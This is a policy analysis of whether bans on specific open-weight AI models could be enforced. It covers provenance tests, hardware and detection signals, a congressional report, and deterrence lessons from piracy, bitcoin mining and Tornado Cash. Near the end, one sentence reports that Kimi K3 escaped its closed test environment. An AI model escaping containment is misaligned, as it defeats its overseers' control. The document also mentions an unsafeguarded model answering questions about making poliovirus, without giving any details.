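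Police couldn't calculate from a seized drive how much computation went into training a model, because the file shows how many weights the model has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. Training computation is roughly 6 × weights × training tokens, counting only the weights the model uses for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so if Moonshot AI had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a made-up figure, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but below the 10^26 in the export rule that the Trump administration dropped.

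A workable statute would probably use tests or training computation to choose which models to ban, then list each one by name along with its derivatives. Enforcers would still need a way to recognise the derivatives.

### Why a hash is not enough

An exact hash won't match a file that has been altered, and compressing a model alters nearly all of it. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so storing each weight in four bits might round 0.1273 to 0.125, and billions of other weights are rounded too. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to identify models, notes that both quantisation and pruning (removing some of the weights) alter the weights. Further training changes the weights slightly. Merging two models averages their weights, so 0.1273 in one and 0.1405 in the other might become 0.1339.

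Most people who want a compressed model presumably download one that somebody else has compressed. An officer with the hashes of the most popular versions could therefore identify many copies in seconds. The list would miss any copy that the owner had altered, and it would need regular updates because new versions would keep appearing.

The labels on download sites are not much help either. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Filling in the parent field is optional, and nobody verifies what uploaders write there.

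### Comparing the weights

Model-provenance tests look for signs that one model came from another. Like perceptual hashes for pictures, they measure resemblance.

These tests can work because training begins with random weights. Two developers who separately train models from scratch end up with very different weights, even if their models behave alike. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative model keeps much of the original's pattern of weights.

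The modelDNA tool samples about half a million numbers from each kind of weight table in a model, always at the same positions, and compares them with samples from known models. One of its measures is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, this is

Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The similarity score equals 1 when the lists are proportional and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The comparison takes about two minutes on a laptop.

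Bin Adil and Aamir then tried the tool on 15 real models whose origins the publishers had documented, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true model-parent pairs and made no false matches among the other 107.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the positions of models' internal units to test whether two models are independent. The unit in position 17 of a model normally resembles the unit in position 17 of its derivative, but has no particular reason to resemble the one in that position in a model trained separately. The test pairs up the most similar units across the two models and checks whether their positions agree. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of agreement at least that strong if the models were independent.

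Among 210 pairs of models, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One derivative had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent. The test's p-values are exact only under certain assumptions about training, and deliberately disguising a model can invalidate them. Zhu and colleagues built another test that tolerates disguise and changes of architecture. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as real p-values would be.

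A merged model has several parents, but the arithmetic is surprisingly convenient. If somebody takes a share α of model *A* and the rest from model *B*, each weight in the merged model is

*w* = α*A* + (1 − α)*B*

Half a million sampled positions therefore give half a million equations with one unknown, and the best-fitting α is the share. Bin Adil and Aamir applied a version of this to a merged model with a published recipe, and estimated the shares to within 0.011 of their true values. An extra parent always improves the fit a little by chance, so their tool reports a merge only when the improvement is large. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier tests looked for a single parent. Its method, tested on 455 models, is designed to find every ancestor at a confidence level chosen in advance.

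Some comparisons are much less reliable. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a common similarity measure, gave a score of 0.91 to two clearly unrelated models, ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B. In *SELF* (2025), two older measures missed some derivatives of Llama 2 7B that people had trained further. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also found that these measures weakened after extensive training, while its own method stayed stable. Each paper promotes a new method, so the comparisons may somewhat favour it, but all three found that the older measures can fail.

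Developers can also plant a mark in a model, typically an odd response to a secret prompt. In *FPEdit* (2025), the marks survived compression almost perfectly and ordinary prompts never set them off, but they faded as the researchers merged in more of another model. *DNF* (2026) tested two older kinds of mark after a round of further training. One still worked every time and the other had vanished. A mark is only useful if the developer planted it before publishing the weights and is willing to reveal the prompt, which a foreign developer may be unwilling to do.

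None of the tests that compare weights can detect distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir say their method cannot detect it, and Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent. Enforcing a ban that covered distilled models would require other evidence, such as records of the training data.

### Judging by the answers alone

When a model runs on somebody else's server, investigators may be able to send it prompts without seeing its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same random prompts and counted how often two of them chose the same next token. Any two language models will sometimes agree, so the test also compares the suspect model with unrelated control models. If the suspect model agreed with the banned model on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 350, a gap that large would almost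 never arise by chance.

In a collection of more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the real relationships between models, and 90–95% of those it reported were correct. The largest model had 4 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The test also assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin.

Similar answers can be misleading evidence that one model was derived from another. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. They relied instead on the order of the training data. A model tends to remember text better if it appeared late in training, and derivatives inherit this pattern. The researchers measured how well a suspect model predicted each of the original model's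 training examples, and checked whether it predicted the later ones better. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 derivatives they tested.

The same idea can work on text alone, without access to the model, but it takes several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most people would publish. A few hundred are enough if the developer repeats the last part of the original training with the data in different orders. But both approaches require the training data in its original order, which American prosecutors could not rely on Moonshot AI to provide.

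### Would this convince a criminal court?

A weight comparison could probably prove beyond reasonable doubt that a seized file is a copy of a banned model, or a compressed copy. The difference between 0.998 and 0.003 is hard to dispute, and a defence expert can repeat the calculation. Tests can also provide strong evidence that a file is a further-trained version of a banned model, especially if several different tests agree.

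With no false matches in 107 published comparisons, the true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The limit should be higher because the comparisons reuse the same 15 models. American judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, so prosecutors would want much larger trials by people who hadn't built the tool. No criminal conviction is widely known to have depended on a model-provenance test.

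Closely related models can also be hard to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a derivative that matches two versions of Mistral-7B equally well. Their tool would report a tie, so if the law banned only one version, a court would presumably have to acquit unless there was other evidence. Even when a merged model's parents are known for certain, lawyers might argue over whether a 5% share from a banned model is enough for the ban to apply.

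A single similarity score can be hard to interpret, as a 2025 argument over two Chinese models showed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) had found that a pattern in a model's attention weights, which govern how it relates one token to another, stays almost identical in known derivatives. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns in Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days, until somebody compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir now print such comparisons beside every score and describe a match only as "statistically consistent with derivation".

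Tests that use only a model's answers are much weaker evidence, particularly if police use them to search for suspects. Most of the models that Nikolić and colleagues tested were derivatives, whereas very few servers in a general sweep would be running the banned model. As an invented example, suppose police test 10,000 servers, of which 100 run it, and the test catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 85 servers that run the model and 198 that don't, so only about 30% of the accusations would be right. Printers that check for gun parts have the same problem, because few print jobs are gun parts. A match might help to justify a warrant, after which experts could examine the weights.

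### The hardware a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is about

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB, and one with 2.8 trillion, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, needs about 1,400 GB. The computer also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

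A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can run the 30-billion-parameter model. In 2026 a used one cost very roughly $1,000, and a new top-end card with 32 GB cost up to about $4,000. Many people already own such a card for playing games. A computer with 32 GB of ordinary memory and no such card can also run the model, though more slowly.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is different. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2,300 GB of fast memory and costs around half a million dollars. A server with 1,500 GB of ordinary memory costs far less, probably tens of thousands of dollars. These prices are approximate because memory prices have swung widely since late 2025.

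The cheaper server would be slow. The model has 104 billion active weights at half a byte each, so the server has to read about 52 GB from memory for every token. If its memory delivers 500 GB a second, it can produce at most about ten tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person to read along, but too slow for a business with many customers. Cost therefore mostly confines the largest open-weight models to data centres, though a small firm or a wealthy hobbyist could run one privately.

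### Signs that a model is running

Investigators can find large deployments through purchases, since few companies sell servers with eight top-end AI chips and those companies generally know their customers. A purchase shows that the buyer can run a giant model, but not that they are running a banned one, because the same server can run any lawful model of that size. Buying a gaming card is even weaker evidence.

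Power use has the same limitation. At full load, a server with eight B300 chips draws around 14 kilowatts, more than ten times what an average American home uses. That would stand out in a house, although an electric car charger can draw nearly as much for a few hours. It would not stand out in a large data centre with thousands of similar machines. A home computer with one gaming card usually draws less than a space heater, and runs at high load only while it is producing an answer. Even where the law let police obtain electricity readings, they could not use them to distinguish a banned model from a lawful one or from a video game.

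A model is easiest to detect from network traffic while it is being downloaded. A 1,400 GB model takes about three hours to download at a gigabit per second and is larger than a typical household's downloads for a month, but a 15 GB model is smaller than many video games. Running the model on the same computer afterwards creates no network traffic. A company that serves the model to customers over the internet does create traffic, but if the traffic is encrypted, an observer would see little more than its amount and timing.

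Computers that accept outside connections are an exception, since one scan found 175,000 of them running Ollama. Investigators may be able to read the model's name on such a computer or send the model prompts. But the owner can change the name, and investigators might need legal permission to do more than look.

Outputs reveal a banned model more often when a company runs it than when an individual does. A company that puts a model into a product exposes it to thousands of strangers, some of whom will wonder where it came from. Someone who uses a model at home to summarise letters may never show anyone the output, and even if they publish some of it, a few paragraphs rarely identify the model.

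Informants are also more likely to expose organisations than hobbyists. A deployment in a data centre involves engineers, managers and suppliers, and any of them might report it, perhaps after losing their job. People who live with a hobbyist might know that the hobbyist uses AI, but few would know which model, and they would see no strange object, as they might with a printed gun. Hobbyists do sometimes talk about their models online, and this may be how they are most likely to attract attention.

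A seized device provides the best evidence, whether it was in a home or a data centre. It may contain the weights, which experts can test, and saved conversations or logs that show when somebody used them. A data centre typically has more records, including access logs kept by people other than the suspect. But police need a reason to seize a device, and in a home they may have no sign of the model beforehand.

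### What the House committees found

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) released their joint report on Chinese models. They studied companies, where detection should be easiest, including Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor. The Select Committee's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says the inquiry began in April with letters to companies.

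One report found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track". A company can download the weights without signing a contract with the developer or paying it anything. According to the report's foreword, a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so spending figures would have revealed little about their use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

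DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had made significant use of 25 model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. The $5,000 cut-off excludes small experiments and would also exclude many home deployments.

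The most telling case is Anysphere, which built its flagship coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, so customers could have been using a derivative of a Chinese model for some time without knowing.

Bot Mutiny reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. This is good evidence that they are popular, but a poor measure of how many are running. One person may download a model repeatedly or never use it, and a company can serve millions of customers from a single download.

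The committees called their case studies of the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so they can't show how common such use is. The companies also gave the committees documents and briefings. Using the models was legal, so the companies had no need to hide it. The committees learned a great deal by asking, but under a ban, companies would have a reason to be less forthcoming.

The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a standard for establishing where models come from, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process.

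Another proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list given to buyers of the models in a product and where they came from. Cursor's customers could have learned about Moonshot's model from such a list if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. Some suppliers would make mistakes because many models have no documented parent, but auditors could check the entries with provenance tests. The list wouldn't reveal a model on a home computer, because the owner isn't selling anything.

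## How much does a ban reduce use when it cannot end it?

Police would rarely notice a banned model on a home computer, so most people who ran one would go unpunished. A ban can still reduce use if enough people worry about being punished or would lose little by giving the model up. Four crackdowns show roughly how large the effect might be: two on file sharing, in Sweden and the United States, one on bitcoin mining in China, and one on a program for hiding cryptocurrency payments. Use fell at first in each case but never stopped for long, though whether it fell in the American case depends on what researchers measured.

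### The expected penalty

For a prison sentence, the expected penalty is *p* × *S*, where *p* is the chance of going to prison in a given year and *S* is the length of the sentence.

Suppose the sentence for running a banned model is five years in prison, but only 1 user in 10,000 goes to prison each year. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the expected penalty for a year's use is about 4.4 hours in prison. If another law has a six-month sentence but 1 user in 100 goes to prison each year, the expected penalty is about 44 hours. The first law would need a 50-year sentence to have the same expected penalty.

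A person who reasoned this way would keep the model if its advantage over the best legal alternative outweighed the expected penalty. Someone who used it to tidy up emails could switch to a legal model and lose almost nothing, so even an expected penalty of 4.4 hours might persuade them. Someone running a fraud that other models refused to help with might keep using it despite an expected penalty of 44 hours.

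### Certainty and severity

In practice, the chance of punishment deters people more than the length of the sentence, although under the formula doubling either has the same effect. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, agrees in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). A 2024 paper on perceived risk from the research company NSI ranks the speed of punishment second, behind certainty and ahead of severity.

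Florida punishes offenders much more harshly once they turn 18, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that arrests for serious crimes hardly dropped after people's eighteenth birthdays.

One explanation is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose someone gives each year in prison 20% less weight than the year before. A five-year sentence then feels like

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 ≈ 3.4 years

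and a ten-year sentence feels like about 4.5. Doubling the sentence has increased the felt penalty by only a third, whereas doubling the chance of getting caught would still double it.

The formula leaves out a good deal. Prison is only part of the punishment, since someone who is arrested may lose their computer, job or friends even if a court acquits them. Many people also obey laws they could safely break, because they think they should. People deciding whether to delete a file don't know the true value of *p*, so they estimate it from what they have heard. NSI notes that these estimates often, though not always, affect how much people break rules. A well-publicised new law can therefore frighten people before anyone has enforced it, and they may stop worrying when nothing happens to anybody they know.

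Most of this research is about ordinary crime such as theft and violence. File sharing is closer to the private use of software.

### Sweden's copyright law

Sharing copyrighted music without permission was already illegal in Sweden when a new enforcement law, known as IPRED, took effect on April 1, 2009. The law mainly raised the chance of getting caught. A copyright owner with evidence against an internet address could now ask a court to order the internet provider to name the customer. Courts would do this only for people who had uploaded protected material or downloaded a lot of it. But that included most file sharers, because BitTorrent, the most popular system, uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest.

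Adermon and Liang (2010), in *Piracy, Music and Movies*, estimated the law's effect from traffic through Sweden's main internet exchange points, where separate networks connect. They compared weekly traffic in Sweden with traffic in Norway and Finland, which had no new law. They subtracted the neighbours' change from Sweden's, a method called difference-in-differences, so that a summer lull or the general growth of the internet wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the law.

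Swedish traffic fell by 40% overnight. It was 22.5% lower over the next three months than a comparison with Norway and Finland would predict, and 14.3% lower over the three months after that. In the last quarter of the year the gap was 1.5%, too small to distinguish from zero. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), the published version of the research, puts the average drop over the first six months at 16%. It also finds that music sales rose by 36% in that period, which makes it more likely that people really were pirating less.

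Piracy must have fallen by a larger percentage than total traffic, because the law gave people no reason to cut back on legal uses such as email. The working paper assumed, based on a German figure, that half of Swedish traffic was piracy, so its estimate of an 18% drop in traffic implies a 37% drop in piracy. If piracy was three quarters of the traffic, the drop was only about 25%.

Few people faced consequences under the law. Five audiobook publishers requested a user's name on its first day, and a few other companies followed, but every case was appealed. When Adermon and Liang wrote their 2010 paper, no provider had handed over any information in response. Several providers had also announced that they would destroy their records of who used which address. The economists blamed the quick recovery on slow and infrequent legal action, and thought that convictions might restore the law's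 effect. TorrentFreak (2014), a news site about file sharing, reported that courts had dealt with only a handful of file sharers in the first few years, while hundreds of thousands of people had taken steps to get around the law.

Some of the recovery in traffic may have come from legal streaming services such as Spotify, which Swedes were taking up at the time, so piracy could have stayed somewhat lower even as total traffic returned to normal. Digital music sales did stay high after sales of physical recordings had slipped back. In a 2010 survey of people who were file sharing less than the year before, 56% gave Spotify as a reason and 34% gave the law. The two reasons are hard to separate, since the law may have prompted people to try Spotify.

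The law took effect during the trial of the people who ran The Pirate Bay, a popular Swedish file-sharing site, and news coverage of the trial may also have frightened people. A law that received less publicity might have had a smaller effect.

### The American record companies' lawsuits

In the United States, by contrast, the record companies pursued many people. On September 8, 2003, their trade association, the RIAA, announced lawsuits against 261 individuals for sharing songs. By October 2007 the industry had sued, threatened or settled with at least 30,000 people, according to *RIAA v. The People*, a history by EFF, which opposed the campaign. Most people paid between $3,000 and $11,000 to settle.

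For an average file sharer, the expected penalty was still tiny. If the industry targeted 30,000 out of 20 million people over four years, each had roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of being targeted in a given year. With a $4,000 settlement, the expected penalty was about $1.50 a year, less than the price of two 99-cent songs on iTunes. The risk was higher for people who offered a thousand songs or more, because the industry targeted them first.

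The first reaction was much bigger than $1.50 would suggest. In telephone surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% in November and December, according to the Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*. It had risen to 18% by February 2004, according to the center's *14% of Internet users say they no longer download music files*. The question didn't distinguish between legal and illegal downloads, so new paid services may explain part of the increase.

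People may well have lied to the interviewers about something that could get them sued. The research firm comScore avoided this problem by monitoring the computers of people who had agreed to it. It found that the number of people using Kazaa, a leading file-sharing program, fell by 15% in the year to November 2003, and that three other programs lost between 9% and 59% of their users. The decline was therefore real, but the surveys probably exaggerated it. Some smaller programs, including BitTorrent, were gaining users by early 2004.

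Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, recorded how many files 2,056 Kazaa users offered from March 2003 to March 2004, without the users' knowledge. According to a passage quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012), most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%, and most lighter sharers cut theirs to about a third. The researchers could not rule out that some users had moved to other networks.

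Even after these cuts, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that plenty of music was still available on the networks. If the number of copies of a popular song had fallen from a hypothetical 10,000 to 1,000, a person looking for it would hardly have noticed. Many users also protected themselves by continuing to download but no longer sharing files. EFF pointed out that the industry had sued only uploaders, so these people ran no apparent risk.

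Other researchers doubted that file sharing had declined at all. In *Is P2P dying or just hiding?*, Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues measured traffic directly on major internet links. Earlier measurements had relied on port numbers, which label the type of traffic, but file-sharing programs had begun to use other ports. The researchers instead looked for signs of file sharing in the traffic itself and found no decline through 2004.

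These findings are compatible because traffic measures the amount of data, which can grow while fewer people share if those people exchange films instead of songs. The lawsuits seem to have made many Americans stop offering music for others to copy, at least for a while, without reducing the total amount of copying. File sharing might have grown even faster without the lawsuits, because home internet connections were improving rapidly, but there was no comparison country like Norway to help test this.

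The lawsuits later became routine and newspapers lost interest. EFF cites figures from the tracking company BigChampagne showing that traffic on file-sharing networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005, and that an average of over 9 million people were using them at any one time in 2007. In December 2008, the industry announced that it would stop suing people in large numbers.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

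China tried to shut down Bitcoin mining, which needs a lot of equipment. Miners run specialised machines that compute hashes of recent transactions, changing one number each time, until a hash falls below a target. The first miner to find such a hash earns new coins. A miner's share of the income is roughly equal to its share of the world's mining computing power, or hashrate.

In spring 2021, China had a little under half of the world's Bitcoin hashrate, the computing power used for mining. The authorities ordered mines to close that May and June. Researchers at Cambridge University recorded China's share as zero in July but above a fifth by September. *Bitcoin mining* (2022), from Cambridge Judge Business School, put the share at 21% in January 2022, second to the United States at 38%, and described a sudden increase in covert mining.

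Mining probably did not disappear and then return on this scale within two months. Cambridge estimated miners' locations from the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, which are groups that combine their computing power and split the rewards. It would have counted a miner in Sichuan as German if they connected through a German proxy, a computer that passes on other people's traffic. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reported that miners had apparently hidden behind foreign proxies until they felt safe. Cambridge also had data from only some pools.

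The closures were real, though. Anyone can estimate the bitcoin network's total hashrate from how quickly new blocks of transactions appear, without knowing where the machines are. The total fell by about half between mid-May and early July 2021. No other event that summer could plausibly explain the drop, so most Chinese mines must have switched off, at least briefly. Many owners then shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and the total had recovered by around the end of the year.

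In November 2025 Reuters reported an estimate from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, that China had about 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining, the third-largest share. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), the service combines data from mining pools with data on machine sales and the spread of the machines' built-in software. Its estimate therefore depends less on internet addresses, but people in China still have reason to hide their mining. Countries' shares also change for reasons unrelated to bans. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) attributes much of the recent movement between countries to poor profits and to investors putting their money into AI instead.

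China probably had more bitcoin computing power four years after the ban than before it, even though its share of the world total fell. The world total passed 1,000 exahashes a second in 2025 (an exahash is a billion billion hashes), so China's 14% would be about 140. Before the ban, the world total was under 200 and China's part was under 100. China didn't necessarily have more machines in 2025, because newer ones are much faster.

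The ban also made mining more profitable for anyone who defied it. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining to the amount of competition, so when the Chinese mines closed, every machine still running earned more coins.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The US sanctions on Tornado Cash came closer than the other three cases to a ban on running particular code. The cryptocurrency system Ethereum keeps a public ledger, on which anyone can see that one account has paid another. Tornado Cash, a set of programs stored on the ledger, hides the connection between the two accounts. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the money to a new account by proving mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. If the pool contains 1,000 deposits, an observer sees 1,000 possible sources for the withdrawal.

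In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change its main programs, so nobody could switch them off. In August 2022 the Treasury Department put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Americans could no longer legally use it for any purpose, including keeping an ordinary salary private. Wilfully violating the sanctions carried up to 20 years in prison.

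*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found an immediate and lasting drop in transaction volume and user diversity. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calculated that deposits fell by 68% in the first 30 days. But Brownworth and colleagues also found that net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) recovered, so frightened users didn't simply drain the pools. Cryptocurrency prices were low in late 2022, which would have reduced dollar volumes somewhat anyway.

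Unlike most software, Tornado Cash became slightly less useful to its remaining users each time someone left, because its privacy depends on how many people use it. Respectable users also had a particular reason to leave, because the ledger permanently records which accounts took money from the pool, and cryptocurrency exchanges could refuse to deal with those accounts.

The sanctions also affected the people who keep Ethereum running. Every 12 seconds the system chooses one participant, called a proposer, to add a block of transactions to the ledger. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) notes that proposers, the builders who assemble the blocks, and users can all influence how well the system resists censorship. A proposer can leave Tornado Cash transactions out, but a transaction needs only one willing proposer. If a fraction *c* of them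 refuse, the average wait is

12 ÷ (1 − *c*) seconds

If 90% refuse, the user waits two minutes on average. Even 99% would add only a 20-minute delay.

Six users challenged the sanctions, and on November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let the Treasury block foreigners' "property", and the judges reasoned that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, a little over two and a half years after adding it.

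The ruling would only partly help someone running a banned AI model. A company such as Moonshot AI may still own the copyright in its weights, so a court could find that the company has a property interest in them. Congress could also avoid the property question by banning use directly.

### Why some effects lasted longer

The cases differ in how easily outsiders could see the activity, what people could do instead, and whether anybody kept enforcing the rules.

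| Case | Visibility | Alternatives | Enforcement after the start | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's law | Other file sharers could see a user's internet address | Spotify, or ways to hide the address | Few and slow cases | Traffic down 16% over six months, then almost back to normal |
| US lawsuits | Same as in Sweden | Paid downloads, other networks, or downloading without uploading | About 30,000 people in four years | Reported downloading halved, then partly recovered, with no clear fall in traffic |
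| China's mining ban | Heavy power use and connections to mining pools | Moving the machines abroad | Further crackdowns, but covert mining continued | Near-total stop for a short time, then about a fifth of the world total |
| Tornado Cash sanctions | Every transaction was public, but without names | Other mixing services, many of them smaller | In force until March 2025, with criminal cases against developers | Lasting fall in volume, while some use continued |

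The Tornado Cash sanctions had the most durable effect, although prosecutors charged the developers and no ordinary American user is widely known to have faced charges merely for using the program. This was probably due in large part to the permanent public record of transactions, which meant users had to worry about what an exchange or a prosecutor might find years later. Swedish file sharers, by contrast, could reasonably conclude after a few months that nobody would pursue them.

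Running a downloaded model on a home computer is harder to detect than file sharing, mining or using Tornado Cash, because those activities required people to keep connecting to other computers, while a downloaded model can run offline for years. The chance of getting caught would therefore probably be lower than in the file-sharing cases, and people might notice this as quickly as the Swedes did. A few well-publicised prosecutions soon after the ban might help, but the American campaign suggests that even thousands of cases can lose their effect once they stop being news.

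A ban reduces use more when people have a lawful substitute. If a law named only one model, its users could switch to a lawful one that did most of the same things, much as Swedes switched from file sharing to Spotify. They would have less reason to switch if the law banned every capable open-weight model, because a hosted service can't offer the same privacy or work offline. Users might also switch to an unlisted copy of the same model under another name, much as Kazaa users moved to smaller networks.

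A downloaded model, unlike Tornado Cash, doesn't get worse when other people stop using it. But if better lawful models kept appearing, many people would stop using a banned one within a year or two even without the ban, and a government could easily mistake this decline for the effect of its ban.

A ban's effect is hard to measure because the ban gives people a reason to hide what they do. Americans may have lied to survey interviewers, file-sharing programs changed their ports, and Chinese miners used foreign proxies, all of which would make the activity look rarer than it was. Public downloads of a banned model might fall by 90% because people had stopped using it, or because they already had it and were passing copies to friends on portable drives.

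On this evidence, a ban on running a particular model would probably reduce its use substantially in the first few months, mostly among people who could easily switch, and some of them would come back if they saw no one being punished. Only China came close to stopping an activity completely. The activity relied on machines that used enormous amounts of electricity, and it stayed near zero for a couple of months at most.

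## Who could be made to comply, and which deployments would remain?

Most companies and some hobbyists would probably obey a ban on a particular AI model, but few criminals or foreign operators would. Past crackdowns show how far total use can fall, but they give less evidence about who continues afterwards, and those people may be the ones the government was worried about.

### The case for acting through companies

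Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that a ban could work. MacCarthy would outlaw only the open-weight models that failed government safety tests. Someone who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. MacCarthy expects that without them the model would go underground and become about as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards.

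Much of the use runs through companies that a government can find. Fireworks, an American firm that runs open-weight models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A cheap private server could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at about ten tokens a second at most, or 864,000 a day, so it would take about 46 million of them to match Fireworks. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Fireworks probably counts its customers' input, which computers process much faster than they generate output. Even so, orders to Fireworks and its competitors would remove a great deal of use without anyone searching a home.

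Employers could also help enforce a ban. A company can delete a model from its servers, block downloads on work laptops and dismiss staff who ignore the ban, all without having to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt. If the law made companies liable for what their employees ran at work, most would have a strong reason to check.

### The reply that the weights are already everywhere

MacCarthy quotes an opposing view from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI. Peng says published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers in the US. The largest models take longer to download, about three hours on a fast connection for a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that is still far less than the months it takes to pass a law.

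MacCarthy overstates how much people depend on platforms, since many would already have the file or could get it from someone else. The argument is much stronger for giant models, which most people can run only on rented hardware, than for small ones that run on computers people already own.

They also disagree about whether stopping law-abiding users is worthwhile, which depends on what makes the model dangerous. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was any good. Stopping an insurance company from sorting claims with that model wouldn't stop someone else from asking it about viruses.

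Getting careful users to comply matters more if the model might do harm that nobody intended. According to MacCarthy, cybersecurity researchers found that Kimi K3 escaped its closed test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. A ban that only honest companies obeyed would still prevent that kind of accident at those companies.

### Does a ban make use harder to see?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open Weight Paradox* that restrictions may shift risks elsewhere without reducing them. People who lose access to a monitored cloud service may run the model on their own machines, rent servers abroad or turn to providers not subject to Western rules.

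Gomes cites a spring 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, which found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Some employees clearly break workplace bans, but the figure doesn't show how many. A company with 5,000 employees counts towards the 69% even if only three of them break the rule. A single survey also can't show whether total use rose or fell after a ban.

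Chip smuggling is Gomes's other main evidence. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Some trade had certainly become hidden, but knowing whether the restrictions backfired would require comparing the smuggled chips with those the rules kept out.

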